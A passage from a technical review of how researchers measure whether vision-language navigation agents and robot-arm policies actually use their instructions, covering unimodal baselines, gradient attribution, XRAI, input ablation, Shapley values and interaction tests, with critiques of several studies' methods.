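Krantz and colleagues think that depth lets an agent learn to move without collisions, and that an agent without it barely begins learning to follow directions. The 0% for the agent with only the instruction and its own history is therefore almost no evidence of how well the words predict the routes. The 17% for the agent without an instruction is more informative, because it shows that an agent can achieve most of the full agent's success by exploiting regularities in the routes. The simple baselines miss these regularities because they collide with things. On the original Room-to-Room graph, where collisions are impossible, a similar random walk succeeded in 16.3% of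 runs.

### Robot arms without instructions

For robot arms, researchers more often remove the instruction than the camera, since an arm without a camera would struggle to grasp anything. In three experiments, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA with the instructions hidden. In the first, on 24 tasks from the simulated household benchmark RoboCasa, it succeeded in 44.6% of runs, compared with 47.8% for a version trained with instructions. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the objects in view were nearly always enough to identify the task.

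In their second experiment, on LIBERO, the policy without instructions did well in the Object suite and failed in the Goal suite. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the same suites with a network of about 90 million parameters, compared with OpenVLA's 7 billion. It has no language encoder and no pretraining on robot data. Instead of an instruction, it receives a vector for each task, which starts out random and is learned during training. The table compares the two studies' success rates in percent. Long is a suite of longer tasks.

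| LIBERO suite | VLA with instructions | VLA without instructions | Small network with a task label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 | 99.0 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 | 98.8 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 | 92.4 |

The Goal suite shows that the two tests measure different things. A policy needs to know which of the ten tasks to do, so it does very badly without an instruction. But it doesn't need to understand the sentence, because an arbitrary label works just as well. In the other suites, the scene alone is nearly enough. A high score on any LIBERO suite is therefore poor evidence that a policy understands its instructions.

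Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose conditions that favoured their network. They trained it separately for each suite and reported the best of several saved versions, as measured on the test itself. The final versions score between 0.6 and 4.4 points lower, which reduces the average over the four suites from 97.6% to 95.1%. These choices are acceptable because the purpose is to show that a policy without language understanding can reach such scores. They add that the result does not count against other policies with high scores, just as someone who passes a written driving test may drive well even though others could pass by memorising the answers.

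The two studies seem to disagree on RoboCasa. Jiang and colleagues' networks succeeded in only 18.8% of runs, compared with the best published result of 79.2%, and they conclude that the benchmark does not have this kind of shortcut. But they trained a separate network for each of the 24 RoboCasa tasks, so none of the networks needed an instruction to identify its task. The low score must come from something else, such as the small network or the 50 demonstrations per task. Lian and colleagues used a larger model and a different version of the benchmark, with a humanoid robot at a table. Their results are better evidence on whether the task can be inferred from the scene, at least for that version.

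In their third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained on the real robot demonstrations of BridgeData V2 and Fractal, then tested in SimplerEnv, a simulation of similar robot setups. The policy trained without instructions reached a fairly low training loss, but its success rate in SimplerEnv was close to zero. Lian and colleagues call this the key evidence for a shortcut in which the model relies on vision and ignores language. The result is evidence that a policy trained without language generalises badly, but it is also evidence against the shortcut in VLAs trained in the normal way. The same type of model with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of SimplerEnv runs, and it should have failed too if it had learned the same rule as the policy without instructions. The lack of instructions may not even be the main reason for the failure, because Jiang and colleagues' small network also scored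 0% in SimplerEnv, and for this benchmark they had given it the instruction through a pretrained text encoder.

### From the baseline to the full model

A strong unimodal score does not prove that the full model is biased. In the mug example, a policy trained without instructions can score 100% by using the colour of the cloth. A policy trained with instructions also scores 100%, whether it uses the cloth or looks for the mug of the named colour. The unimodal baseline is a separate policy, so its score does not show which of these methods the full model uses.

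The Object suite is a real example of this. Lian and colleagues' policy did no worse there when trained without instructions. But when Grant and colleagues tested policies with an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept succeeding while π0.5 mostly failed. The data made it possible to do without the instruction, but of these two policies, only OpenVLA-OFT came close to doing so.

A weak unimodal score does not rule out a shortcut that needs two inputs. Suppose a new set of demonstrations contains these four cases equally often.

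| Instruction | Cloth | Position of the red mug | Correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | brown | left | left |
| blue | brown | left | right |
| red | white | right | right |
| blue | white | right | left |

Without the instruction, a policy can see both mugs but cannot know which one to pick up, so it is right half the time. Without the camera, it knows the colour but not the side, and is again right half the time. In terms of information, neither input alone reduces the uncertainty about the side, while the two together remove all of it:

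I(A; L) = 0, I(A; V) = 0, I(A; L, V) = 1 bit

Here A is the choice of side. Both unimodal baselines are at chance and the full model scores 100%, but this is not proof of grounding, because the full model may have memorised the four combinations of word and cloth without comparing the word with the colour of a mug. A model that did this would go left if someone put the red mug on the right on a brown cloth and asked for it.

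The policy trained without instructions failed on LIBERO's Goal suite, but a policy with all its inputs could still follow a similar rule there. It could associate each sentence with one fixed destination and use the camera only to guide the arm there. Training without instructions cannot reveal this rule, because it depends on the instruction. Training without a camera may not reveal it either, because the arm could fail at the grasp even if it went to the right place.

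## Gradient scores for vision, language and previous action

Researchers can compute gradient scores for a finished policy without altering its weights or inputs, so the scores describe that policy, whereas a unimodal baseline describes a retrained one. The gradient of an output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Training software already calculates gradients to adjust the weights, so one more backward pass gives the gradient for every feature.

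Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues proposed such scores for embodied agents in *MAFEA*, presented at a 2022 workshop, and renamed the framework MAEA in the 2023 paper. They hoped to use it to group failures and to find modelling and dataset biases before an agent is deployed. It applies to any differentiable policy, and they tried it on four that other researchers had trained on ALFRED. Two of these, the Baseline that Shridhar and colleagues published with the dataset and its successor MOCA, are recurrent networks (LSTMs), which carry a memory vector from one step to the next. MOCA also has separate branches for choosing an action and selecting an object. The other two, ET and HiTUT, are transformers. ET, from *Episodic Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Pashevich, Schmid and Sun, 2021), attends to every image since the start of the run. HiTUT does not use earlier instructions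 when it predicts the current action.

### From a gradient to a percentage

Jain and colleagues take their measurement where the inputs meet, at what they call the penultimate fusion layer. In the Baseline, as Shridhar and colleagues describe it, this point comes just before the LSTM:

u_t = [v_t ; x̂_t ; a_(t−1)]

h_t = LSTM(u_t, h_(t−1))

Here v_t is the vector of image features, x̂_t is a weighted average of the encoded words, a_(t−1) is a vector for the previous action, and h_t is the memory. A final layer computes a score for each possible action from h_t and u_t, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For each step of a run, the method is as follows:

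1. Run the policy and find the most likely action and its probability p.
2. Compute the gradient of p with respect to each feature x_i in the three vectors.
3. Multiply each gradient by the value of its feature: α_i = x_i · ∂p/∂x_i. This is the Grad⊙Input score.
4. Combine the scores of each modality m into one number with the L2 norm: A_m = √(Σ α_i²).
5. Divide by the total: share of m = 100 · A_m / (A_vision + A_language + A_previous).

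The multiplication in the third step is necessary because raw gradients depend on the scale of the features. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts a person's capital from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the total in the second investment. But if the person invested $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000. The same applies to image and language features. If a network stored its image features at ten times their size and divided the next layer's weights by ten, its actions would stay the same and its image gradients would fall to a tenth, but the product of gradient and value would not change.

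Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, explain what the product estimates. It is a first-order approximation of how much the output would change if the feature were zero:

f(x) − f(x with x_i = 0) ≈ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The two sides are equal in a linear model, but in a neural network the right-hand side uses the slope at a single point, which can be misleading over a larger distance. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of LSTM gates, which have a gradient near zero when they are almost fully open or shut, even though the inputs that keep them there can matter a lot. Two of the four policies have such gates.

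Zero is also an arbitrary reference point. A black image would usually produce nonzero features, so a feature vector of zeros does not represent a missing camera. If a language feature equals 2 for every instruction and has a gradient of 0.1, it adds 0.2 to the language score at every step, although it cannot help the agent tell one instruction from another. An agent can therefore have a high language score even if it would do the same thing whatever the instruction.

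Jain and colleagues compute gradients for the action to which the policy gives the highest probability, because they want to know which inputs led to the agent's decision. If the agent moves ahead where the demonstrator turned right, a gradient for the right turn identifies inputs that could have produced a better action, but doesn't explain the mistake. They rejected the training loss for a similar reason, since it measures distance from the demonstrator's actions. They also considered using the pixel mask with which the agent selects an object, but a mask favours vision and exists only for some actions.

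Differentiating the loss gives the same percentages at any single step as differentiating the probability of the demonstrated action, p_expert. The usual loss for choosing actions is −log p_expert, and its gradient is the gradient of p_expert multiplied by −1/p_expert, which is the same for every feature. Using the probability of the predicted action also gives these percentages wherever the agent agrees with the demonstrator. The three options differ only where the agent errs and in how much weight each step gets in an average.

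### How pooling decides the ranking

The fourth step combines hundreds or thousands of scores into one per modality, and the rule used can determine which modality ranks highest. Suppose the scores at one step are (0.6, 0, 0, 0) for vision, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) for language and (0.3, 0.3) for the previous action. The table gives the resulting shares in percent.

| Pooling rule | Vision | Language | Previous action |
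|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 39 | 33 | 28 |
| L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Largest absolute value | 52 | 22 | 26 |
| L1 norm divided by number of features | 21 | 36 | 43 |

Each of the three modalities has the highest score under at least one rule for combining feature scores. Jain and colleagues prefer the L2 norm because it includes every feature, unlike the maximum, and gives less weight than the L1 norm to the many scores close to zero. They chose not to divide by the number of features because they think the score should reflect the modelling bias a designer introduces by giving one modality more features. Their published comparison uses unscaled norms, but in an appendix on limitations they argue that comparing policies fairly requires scaling by the size of the vectors, because networks with longer vectors start with smaller values in each position.

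Vector length can have a large effect. In the Baseline, the image vector has 2,500 features, while the language encoder has a hidden size of 100. If image and language features had scores of the same typical size, the L2 norm for vision would be five times that for language, and the L1 norm 25 times. Some of the Baseline's apparent preference for vision could come from this difference in length.

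The L2 norm also depends on how a network spreads information over its features. If one language feature with a score of 1.0 is replaced with four identical copies, each with a quarter of the original weight, the network still computes the same function, but the L2 norm falls from 1.0 to 0.5. In the example above, language would have 49% instead of 33% if its scores were concentrated in a single feature. Two policies that respond identically to every image and instruction can therefore have different percentages. The L1 norm does not have this problem, since the four scores still add up to 1.0, but it lets thousands of negligible scores accumulate.

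All four rules ignore whether a feature raises or lowers the probability of the action. If two language features had scores of +0.25 and two had −0.25, the estimated effects of setting them to zero would cancel out, but the L2 norm would still be 0.5. The pooled scores therefore no longer estimate the effect of removing a modality, although estimating that effect was the original justification for Grad⊙Input. Shapley values don't require pooling because researchers calculate them by replacing whole modalities.

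### Confident steps count for less

The softmax function introduces another distortion, which follows from its formula, although Jain and colleagues do not discuss it. Let z_j be the score of action j before the softmax and k the predicted action. Then

∂p_k/∂x_i = p_k · (∂z_k/∂x_i − Σ_j p_j · ∂z_j/∂x_i)

With only two actions, this simplifies to p(1 − p) · ∂(z₁ − z₂)/∂x_i. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the policy gives both actions equal probability and 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, when it gives one action 99%. The factor cancels out of the percentages within one step, but not if someone averages the norms over many steps before converting them to percentages. That seems to be the procedure here, since the paper describes its result as "the percentage of average attribution per modality".

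In a hypothetical run, the agent is 99% confident at nine routine steps and undecided at one. Before the softmax, the gradient norms are 0.1 for vision, 0.1 for language and 0.8 for the previous action at each routine step, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at the undecided step. Converting each step's norms to percentages and then averaging gives the previous action 73%, vision 15% and language 12%. Averaging the norms after the softmax and then converting to percentages gives vision 47%, the previous action 28% and language 25%, because the undecided step outweighs the other nine combined.

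Giving more weight to undecided steps might be desirable if those are the steps where the agent has to choose between objects. But a policy can also be undecided about something unimportant, such as whether to look down before or after a turn, and it can be very sure of the wrong object. The effect also complicates comparisons between policies. Jain and colleagues note that HiTUT, the best of the four policies, has low scores for all three modalities, but this could simply mean that HiTUT was usually confident. Shrikumar and colleagues had already warned that scores shrink for confident predictions. They recommended using the values before the softmax and subtracting the average over all classes, so that a feature that raises every class equally gets a score of zero.

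### What the four policies showed

For the trained policies, Jain and colleagues took 100 of the 820 validation runs in familiar rooms. They moved each policy along the demonstrator's route and computed the shares for the action it would have chosen at each step. They made the untrained versions by giving each policy random weights from five seeds. The paper charts the shares and describes them as follows.

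| Policy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Mostly previous action | Balanced, with a preference for vision |
| MOCA | Mostly previous action | Language slightly ahead |
| ET | Mostly previous action and vision, very little language | Vision far ahead |
| HiTUT | Balanced | Balanced, with a preference for vision |

The paper describes the Baseline inconsistently. The main text ranks vision highest, but the caption of a chart of the scores over the run ranks the previous action first, vision second and language last. The main text also calls the Baseline's attributions balanced, then a page later refers to its low attribution to language. The ranking matters for the diagnosis because a policy that mostly repeats its previous action has a different problem from one that responds to the room and neglects the instruction.

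These shares indicate which of the current vectors influenced the action, but only roughly which modality the influence came from. MOCA processes each image with filters that depend on the instruction, so some of the influence of language reaches the fusion layer inside the image vector and counts as vision. In the Baseline, the weighting of the words depends on a memory of earlier images, so some of the influence of vision counts as language. That memory, h_(t−1), is also an input to the LSTM, but none of the three shares includes it.

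ET's design may explain part of the result. Pashevich and colleagues designed ET to predict each action from the transformer's output at the position of the current image. Transformer layers add their results to what a token already contains, so the image features have a direct route to the prediction, while the words and the previous action can reach it only through attention. But the previous action already had a large share in the untrained ET, so the direct route cannot be the whole explanation.

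Jain and colleagues did not compare their shares with the effect of removing or changing an input. The closest thing to a check on ET comes from Pashevich and colleagues, who trained versions of the network with different amounts of history. Without any images, success in familiar rooms was 0.5%, which fits the high share for vision. Without previous actions, it was 23.7%, compared with 33.8% for a version that received the last action. A ten-point loss seems large for an input with very little attribution.

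Both results can still be right. If any one mistake ruined a run of 50 steps, an extra mistake in 0.7% of steps would be enough to explain the difference. An input that matters so rarely would barely affect an average over all steps. The version without previous actions is also a separately trained policy. When ET was given all its previous actions instead of just the last one, success fell to 27.1%. Pashevich and colleagues suggest that the policy overfitted the demonstrations or relied on a correlation in the action history that was not causal, which would be the kind of shortcut that Thomason and colleagues found in Room-to-Room.

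The shares also varied little within a run. Jain and colleagues had expected vision and the previous action to matter more at the start, while the agent explores, and language to matter more towards the end. They suggest that the policies need better designs or training because the pattern stayed much the same. Their expectation is questionable, since an agent can need the instruction as much for its first turn as for its last. But the inputs an agent needs do change from step to step, and the scores barely differed even between movements and actions on objects in the three policies for which the researchers compared them.

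Earlier results for the Baseline suggest that the scores should differ between kinds of step. In the single-step tests, training without language hurt the Baseline much more at going to the next place than at heating something. Either the trained policy uses its inputs in nearly the same proportions at every kind of step, or the scores are not sensitive enough to detect the difference. Blanking the instruction for the same trained policy at each kind of step would help decide between these explanations.

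Restricting the analysis to the demonstrator's route also affects the scores. Jain and colleagues did this because most of the policies often fail and get stuck in irrelevant situations, such as facing a wall. But the Room-to-Room results suggested that the previous action is a better guide along a demonstrated route than when the agent acts alone. And if a policy gets stuck because it keeps repeating MoveAhead, its reliance on the previous action does the most harm during the steps in front of the wall, so excluding those steps hides a failure that the analysis was meant to explain.

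### Scores before and after training

Jain and colleagues attribute the scores before training to the architecture, since an untrained network has seen no data, and the change during training to the data. They also observe that policies with more balanced scores before training perform better. With four policies, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. The policies also differ in many other ways that affect success, including their visual networks, so this is weak evidence that balanced starting scores are useful.

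The choice of starting weights is a problem for the first half of the argument. Doubling the initial values in the previous-action vectors would double the previous action's score without any change to the architecture, as long as the gradients stayed about the same. Conventions for random weights can differ between types of layer, and all four policies take the previous-action vector directly from a table of learned values, whereas the image and the words go through several layers first. This might be why the previous action dominated in the untrained Baseline and MOCA. Repeating the measurement with starting values of different sizes would test this explanation.

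The untrained policies probably also depended on earlier training, because all four use visual networks that were trained beforehand and stay frozen while the policy learns. Pashevich and colleagues trained ET's visual network on 325,000 images from the ALFRED demonstrations. If the untrained ET kept this network, its scores already reflected the dataset. If its visual network had random weights instead, the comparison before and after training includes the effect of replacing that network.

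The results show a problem with the second half of the argument. The Baseline and MOCA both started with most of their attribution on the previous action and trained on ALFRED, but the Baseline ended up with a preference for vision (according to the main text) and MOCA with a slight preference for language. If the change measured the data, it should have gone in the same direction for both models. A network's architecture and training method affect what it learns from a dataset, so the contributions of data and architecture don't simply add up.

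A cleaner experiment would vary either the data for a fixed model, as Xing and colleagues did, or the model for fixed data, as Gerigk and colleagues did. The precision of the starting scores is also somewhat uncertain, because a caption in the paper gives 10 runs for each untrained policy, while the appendix gives 100 runs for both trained and untrained policies.

### Balanced scores without grounding

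Jain and colleagues describe HiTUT's scores as "sufficiently balanced", which suggests that a good policy should draw on all its inputs. The two-mug example shows why balance is not a sign of grounding. In the version with four combinations of word and cloth, let L be +1 for "red" and −1 for "blue", let Z be +1 for a brown cloth and −1 for a white one, and let P be +1 if the red mug is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. If positive scores send the arm left, a grounded policy can compute the side as

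s = L · P

and a policy that has memorised the combinations of word and cloth can compute it as

s = L · Z

In the demonstrations P and Z are always equal, so both policies are always right. For the first policy, the Grad⊙Input score of the word is L · ∂(L·P)/∂L = L·P, and the score of the mug's position is also L·P. For the second policy, both scores are L·Z. All these scores are +1 or −1. Since the cloth and the mug's position both come from the camera, the attribution for each policy is 50% language and 50% vision at every demonstrated choice. The scores correctly show that each policy uses the two inputs together, but not which information it uses from the image.

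The two scores also add up to twice the output. Setting the word to zero brings s to zero, and so does setting both inputs to zero, but separate scores cannot show that the effect of one input depends on the other. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that scores from Grad⊙Input and several related methods match the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly. *GridVQA-X*, a test for models that answer questions about images, found that widely used attribution methods failed to distinguish genuine spatial reasoning from shortcuts that combine image and text.

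### Following the instruction word by word

More detailed scores can indicate which words or parts of the image matter. For language, Jain and colleagues apply Grad⊙Input to the vectors that represent the individual words, before the language encoder. They take the largest absolute value in each word's vector as the score of that word, α_i. An agent that works through its instructions should shift its attention towards the end of the text as the run proceeds. To test this, they compute a focus centre, the average position of the words, weighted by their scores and divided by the number of words n:

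c = Σ i · α_i / (n · Σ α_i)

For the instruction "take mug to sink", the scores of the four words might be 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 early in the run. The weighted positions add up to 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.1, and dividing by 4 gives a focus centre of 0.525. Near the end, scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 give 3.3 / 4 = 0.825. The centre would be 0.625 if all four words had equal scores, but also if "take" and "sink" each had 0.5 and the other words had 0. A value near the middle can therefore mean that the focus is spread evenly or split between the two ends.

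The focus centre rose steadily during the run in MOCA but not in the Baseline or ET. Jain and colleagues consider this consistent with the larger share of language in MOCA. They left out HiTUT because it uses earlier instructions differently.

The earlier study *Are you doing what I say?* (Chiang, Yeh and colleagues, 2021) found nearly the opposite for the Baseline and MOCA. ALFRED records which sentence of the instructions each demonstrated action belongs to, so the study checked at every step whether the word with the largest gradient was in the right sentence. The table gives the percentage of steps at which it was.

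| Policy | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59 | 36 |
| MOCA | 38 | 35 |
| Expected by chance | 29 | 33 |

In familiar rooms, the Baseline was much better than MOCA at matching its steps to sentences. The correct sentence comes later in the text as the agent progresses, so the Baseline's strongest word must often have moved forward too, although its focus centre did not show the same trend.

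Differences in method could account for some of this. Chiang and colleagues used the plain gradient of the loss, without multiplying by the input, and looked only at the highest-scoring word. The focus centre includes all the words, so if the top word has 5% of the total score, moving it from the first position to the last shifts the centre by less than 0.05. The Baseline also receives a one-line goal before the step-by-step instructions. If the goal matters throughout the run and the word scores include it, it would keep the centre closer to the start, whereas Chiang and colleagues considered only the step-by-step instructions. Until someone applies both measures to the same steps, the claim that only MOCA's focus moves through the instructions remains uncertain.

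In new rooms, the gradients of both policies identified the right sentence barely more often than chance. The Baseline's ability to match steps to sentences seems to have depended on familiar rooms, which would fit a policy that had learned which part of a task belongs to which view. But the result depends on the measure. When Chiang and colleagues used attention weights instead of gradients, they identified the right sentence at 44% of steps in new rooms for MOCA and 35% for the Baseline.

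A focus on the right sentence is also poor evidence that the agent acts on it. MOCA completed 19.2% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 3.7% for the Baseline, despite its lower score in the table. Chiang and colleagues then added a counter to MOCA that steers attention to one sentence at a time. When they supplied the correct count, attention was on the right sentence at 99% of steps, but the agent completed only 6.2% of tasks. When the network learned to estimate the count, attention was on the right sentence at 78% of steps and the agent completed 19.5% of tasks. They conclude that better alignment improves performance, but the evidence is weak because the gain over the original MOCA was only 0.3 percentage points and the version with nearly perfect attention did far worse.

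An agent might move its focus forward without recognising that it has finished a step in the instructions. Both the Baseline and MOCA learn, as a side task, to estimate how much of the run has passed. If most runs proceed at a similar pace, a policy could move through the text according to the number of time steps elapsed, and its focus centre would rise steadily, as MOCA's did.

The study also found that scores depend on the layer where researchers measure them. With the correct count supplied, the word with the largest gradient was in the right sentence at only 74% of steps, even though attention was on the right sentence at 99%. Chiang and colleagues think the LSTM text encoder had carried information between sentences, so attention to one sentence also picked up words from its neighbours. Jain and colleagues compute their modality shares after this mixing and their word scores before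 it.

### Regions of the image

Scores for single pixels tend to be noisy and hard to interpret, so for images Jain and colleagues use XRAI, a method that ranks whole regions. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, built it on integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference image x′ to the actual image x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + s(x − x′))/∂x_i ds

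Here F is the output to explain, x_i is the value of one pixel and s runs from 0 at the reference image to 1 at the actual one. Because the method uses many points on the path, its result depends less on the slope at a single point than Grad⊙Input does. But a pixel whose value matches the reference always scores zero. With a black reference image, for instance, the middle of a black beetle scores zero for the label "beetle". Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore use both a black and a white reference, so that every pixel differs from at least one.

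XRAI then divides the image into segments of similar colour, at six levels of detail, and widens each segment slightly to include its edges. It adds up the pixel scores in each segment and divides the total by the segment's area. The segment with the highest result ranks first, and XRAI repeats the calculation for the remaining segments until it has covered the image. For example, if a mug covers 200 pixels with a total score of 0.10 and a microwave covers 1,000 pixels with a total of 0.30, the mug ranks first because it has more attribution per pixel.

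Jain and colleagues show one example in which the Baseline correctly chose to pick something up but drew a poor mask that covered a microwave, a mug and a tomato. In the XRAI map for the choice of action, parts of the microwave ranked high and the tomato ranked low. They present this as a way to examine failures in which the agent chooses the right action but the wrong object.

The map has at least two possible explanations. The policy may have failed to find the target object. Or it may have found the object but not needed it to choose the action, because Pickup is the same action for a mug and a tomato, and a microwave at close range may have been a reliable sign in training that it was time to pick something up. The microwave would then be part of a scene shortcut. Testing this second explanation would require removing the microwave from the image, or putting it in a scene where picking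 something up is wrong, to see whether the policy still chooses Pickup.

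## Replacing inputs while the agent runs, and dividing the credit

Another way to measure an input's contribution is test-time ablation. Researchers keep the trained weights, replace one input with something uninformative, such as a black image or an empty sentence, then let the agent run and count how often it still succeeds. The result includes the effects of early mistakes on later steps, whereas a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change at a single step.

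### Masking words and objects in navigation

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, tested nine agents this way on three datasets. Room-to-Room and the English part of Room-across-Room are set indoors, with longer and less direct routes in Room-across-Room. Touchdown is set on city streets. They masked either all the nouns in the instructions or all the direction words (left, right, back, front, forward and stop). Masking any words makes an instruction harder to follow, so they also ran controls that masked the same number of random words. The table gives the change in success for six of the agents, as a percentage of each agent's original success rate.

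| Agent and dataset | Nouns masked | Control for nouns | Direction words masked | Control for direction words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop, Room-to-Room | −36 | −31 | −23 | −11 |
| PREVALENT, Room-to-Room | −20 | −8 | −11 | −3 |
| VLN-HAMT, Room-across-Room | −32 | −23 | −28 | −9 |
| RCONCAT, Touchdown | −34 | −44 | −73 | −22 |
| ARC, Touchdown | −36 | −55 | −90 | −23 |
| VLN-Transformer, Touchdown | −6 | −15 | −45 | −8 |

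EnvDrop lost 36% of its successes when nouns were masked, but it lost 31% in the control, which masked the same number of random words. Most of the damage may therefore come from masking any words, not nouns in particular. On Touchdown, masking nouns did less harm than masking random words, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that outdoor agents understand objects poorly. But nouns make up about a sixth of the words in Touchdown, so the control also hides about a sixth of the direction words, such as "left" and "stop", on which these agents depend heavily. Two of the three agents still lost about a third of their successes without nouns.

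Zhu and colleagues also masked objects in the images of the indoor datasets by filling the box around each object with the average colour of its surroundings. Masking only the objects mentioned in the instruction reduced success by 5% to 24%, which was 2 to 5 percentage points more than masking an equal number of random objects. Masking the nouns in the text reduced the same agents' success by 20% to 48%. Zhu and colleagues infer that the agents pay unequal attention to text and images, and they doubt that the agents reliably match words to objects. The small difference between masking mentioned objects and random ones supports this doubt. The comparison between text and images is weaker evidence, because masking a word removes it completely, while a masked object's box still shows where the object stood and leaves the shape of the room intact.

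An agent may also receive the same information twice. In *Seeing is Believing?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested DUET, a navigation agent that chooses its moves with two branches, one for a map of the places it has seen and one for its immediate surroundings. With random noise instead of images in the second branch, the agent succeeded 48.7% of the time in new buildings, compared with 51.6% for the normal agent. They take this and similar results to mean that current navigation agents are insensitive to changes in the visual scene. However, the map branch still had the real images, and the agent kept its information about objects and positions. They had also fine-tuned a version of the agent for each kind of input, so the version with noise could learn to rely on the map branch.

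### Blank instructions and black images

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs on altered versions of the LIBERO robot-arm tasks. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25.3 points on average, less than almost any other kind of change. A model could cope with new wording because it understands language well or because it hardly uses the instruction. To find out which, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction. Its success in the Object suite barely changed, and they report a significant drop only in the Long suite. They conclude that the model ignores language and behaves like a vision-action model.

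That account is hard to accept for the Goal suite, where the scene does not identify the task. When Xie and Alanwar gave OpenVLA-OFT gibberish or an empty instruction there, it completed 10% to 13% of runs, about the rate expected from guessing among the ten tasks. A single version trained on all the suites completed 10% of runs in the Goal suite, 82% to 86% in the Spatial suite and 100% in the Object suite. The original abstract of LIBERO-Plus claimed that models tend to ignore instructions completely, but the 2026 conference abstract by Fei and colleagues omits this claim.

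Other models and benchmarks give different results. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0, when given the same generic command for every task, such as "do something", succeeded in 29.2% of runs in the Spatial suite, 43.4% in Object, 2.2% in Goal and 30.2% in Long. In *MESA* (2026), a benchmark that varies the objects and their positions between runs, π0.5 succeeded far less often when given randomly chosen instructions.

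Fei and colleagues also replaced the camera images with black frames. Success was close to zero when both cameras were black, but three models still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of runs when only the camera facing the table was black, using the camera on the robot's wrist. A test that removes only the table camera therefore underestimates how much these models depend on vision.

### What to put in place of an input

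π0's lower success rate in the Object suite has two possible explanations. The policy may have relied on the instruction even though the scenes there identify the task. Or it may not have needed the instruction, but "do something" was so unlike its training instructions that it disrupted the movement. With a correction method called Residual Affordance Steering, π0 succeeded in 96.2% of runs with the same generic command. This confirms that the other inputs contained enough information, but not why the unmodified policy failed.

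Images raise the same problem. The network must always receive some image, and a plain grey one never occurred in training. It can produce unusual internal values and erratic movements even if the policy was making little use of the camera at that moment, and the test then exaggerates the camera's importance.

More natural replacements have the opposite fault of leaving information in. A blurred image still shows roughly where the large objects are. An average of many images from the same suite shows the table and where objects usually stand, which may be enough for a policy with an instruction shortcut to succeed. The success rate after ablation therefore depends on both the replacement and the policy, and the simplest check is to repeat the test with several replacements.

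### Redundant and complementary inputs

Even with an ideal replacement, removing one input at a time can mislead. Let v(S) be the success rate when the inputs in the set S are intact and the others have been replaced. For vision V and language L there are four such values: v(V, L), v(V), v(L) and v(∅), where ∅ means that both are missing. The leave-one-out score of vision is the loss from removing it alone:

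LOO(V) = v(V, L) − v(L)

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, instead average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. With two inputs, vision comes either first or second:

φ(V) = ½ [v(V) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(V, L) − v(L)]

The two Shapley values always add up to v(V, L) − v(∅), the total gain from having both inputs. A third quantity, the interaction, measures how far the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains:

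I(V, L) = v(V, L) − v(V) − v(L) + v(∅)

The table works through three simple cases.

| Case | v(∅) | v(V) | v(L) | v(V, L) | Leave-one-out, V and L | Shapley, V and L | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input matters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Either input is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |
| Both inputs are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | +1 |

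Leave-one-out fails when the inputs are redundant. If either input is enough, removing one makes no difference, so both scores are zero, as if the agent used neither. Shapley values correct this, but they divide the credit equally both when the inputs can replace each other and when the agent has to combine them. An agent that could do every task from the scene alone or from the sentence alone would have equal Shapley values for the two inputs, even if it never related a word to an object. Only the sign of the interaction between the inputs distinguishes these two cases.

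A positive interaction does not prove grounding either. In the first mug example, where the red mug is always on the left, one robot might look for the mug of the named colour while another has learned "red means left". If both pick a mug at random when the instruction is blank and cannot grasp anything without their cameras, then each has v(V, L) = 1, v(V) = 0.5, and 0 for the other two values. This gives both robots a Shapley value of 0.75 for vision and 0.25 for language, and an interaction of +0.5. As long as the mugs stay where they were in training, no calculation from these four success rates can distinguish the robots.

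### An earlier test for interactions

Researchers who study models that classify pairs of images and texts had already looked for a way to isolate interactions. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, proposed a method called EMAP. It replaces a trained model's outputs with the closest approximation that treats text and image separately, then measures how much accuracy is lost. With N texts t and N images v, and the model's score f for each answer, the approximation is:

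f̂(t_i, v_i) = (1/N) Σ_j f(t_i, v_j) + (1/N) Σ_j f(t_j, v_i) − (1/N²) Σ_j Σ_k f(t_j, v_k)

The first term is the average score for a text across all the images, the second is the average score for an image across all the texts, and the third is the overall average. The method needs no blank inputs because it pairs each real text with every real image. Some pairs may be odd, such as a question about a dog with a picture of a kitchen, but the text and the image are each the kind of input the model normally receives.

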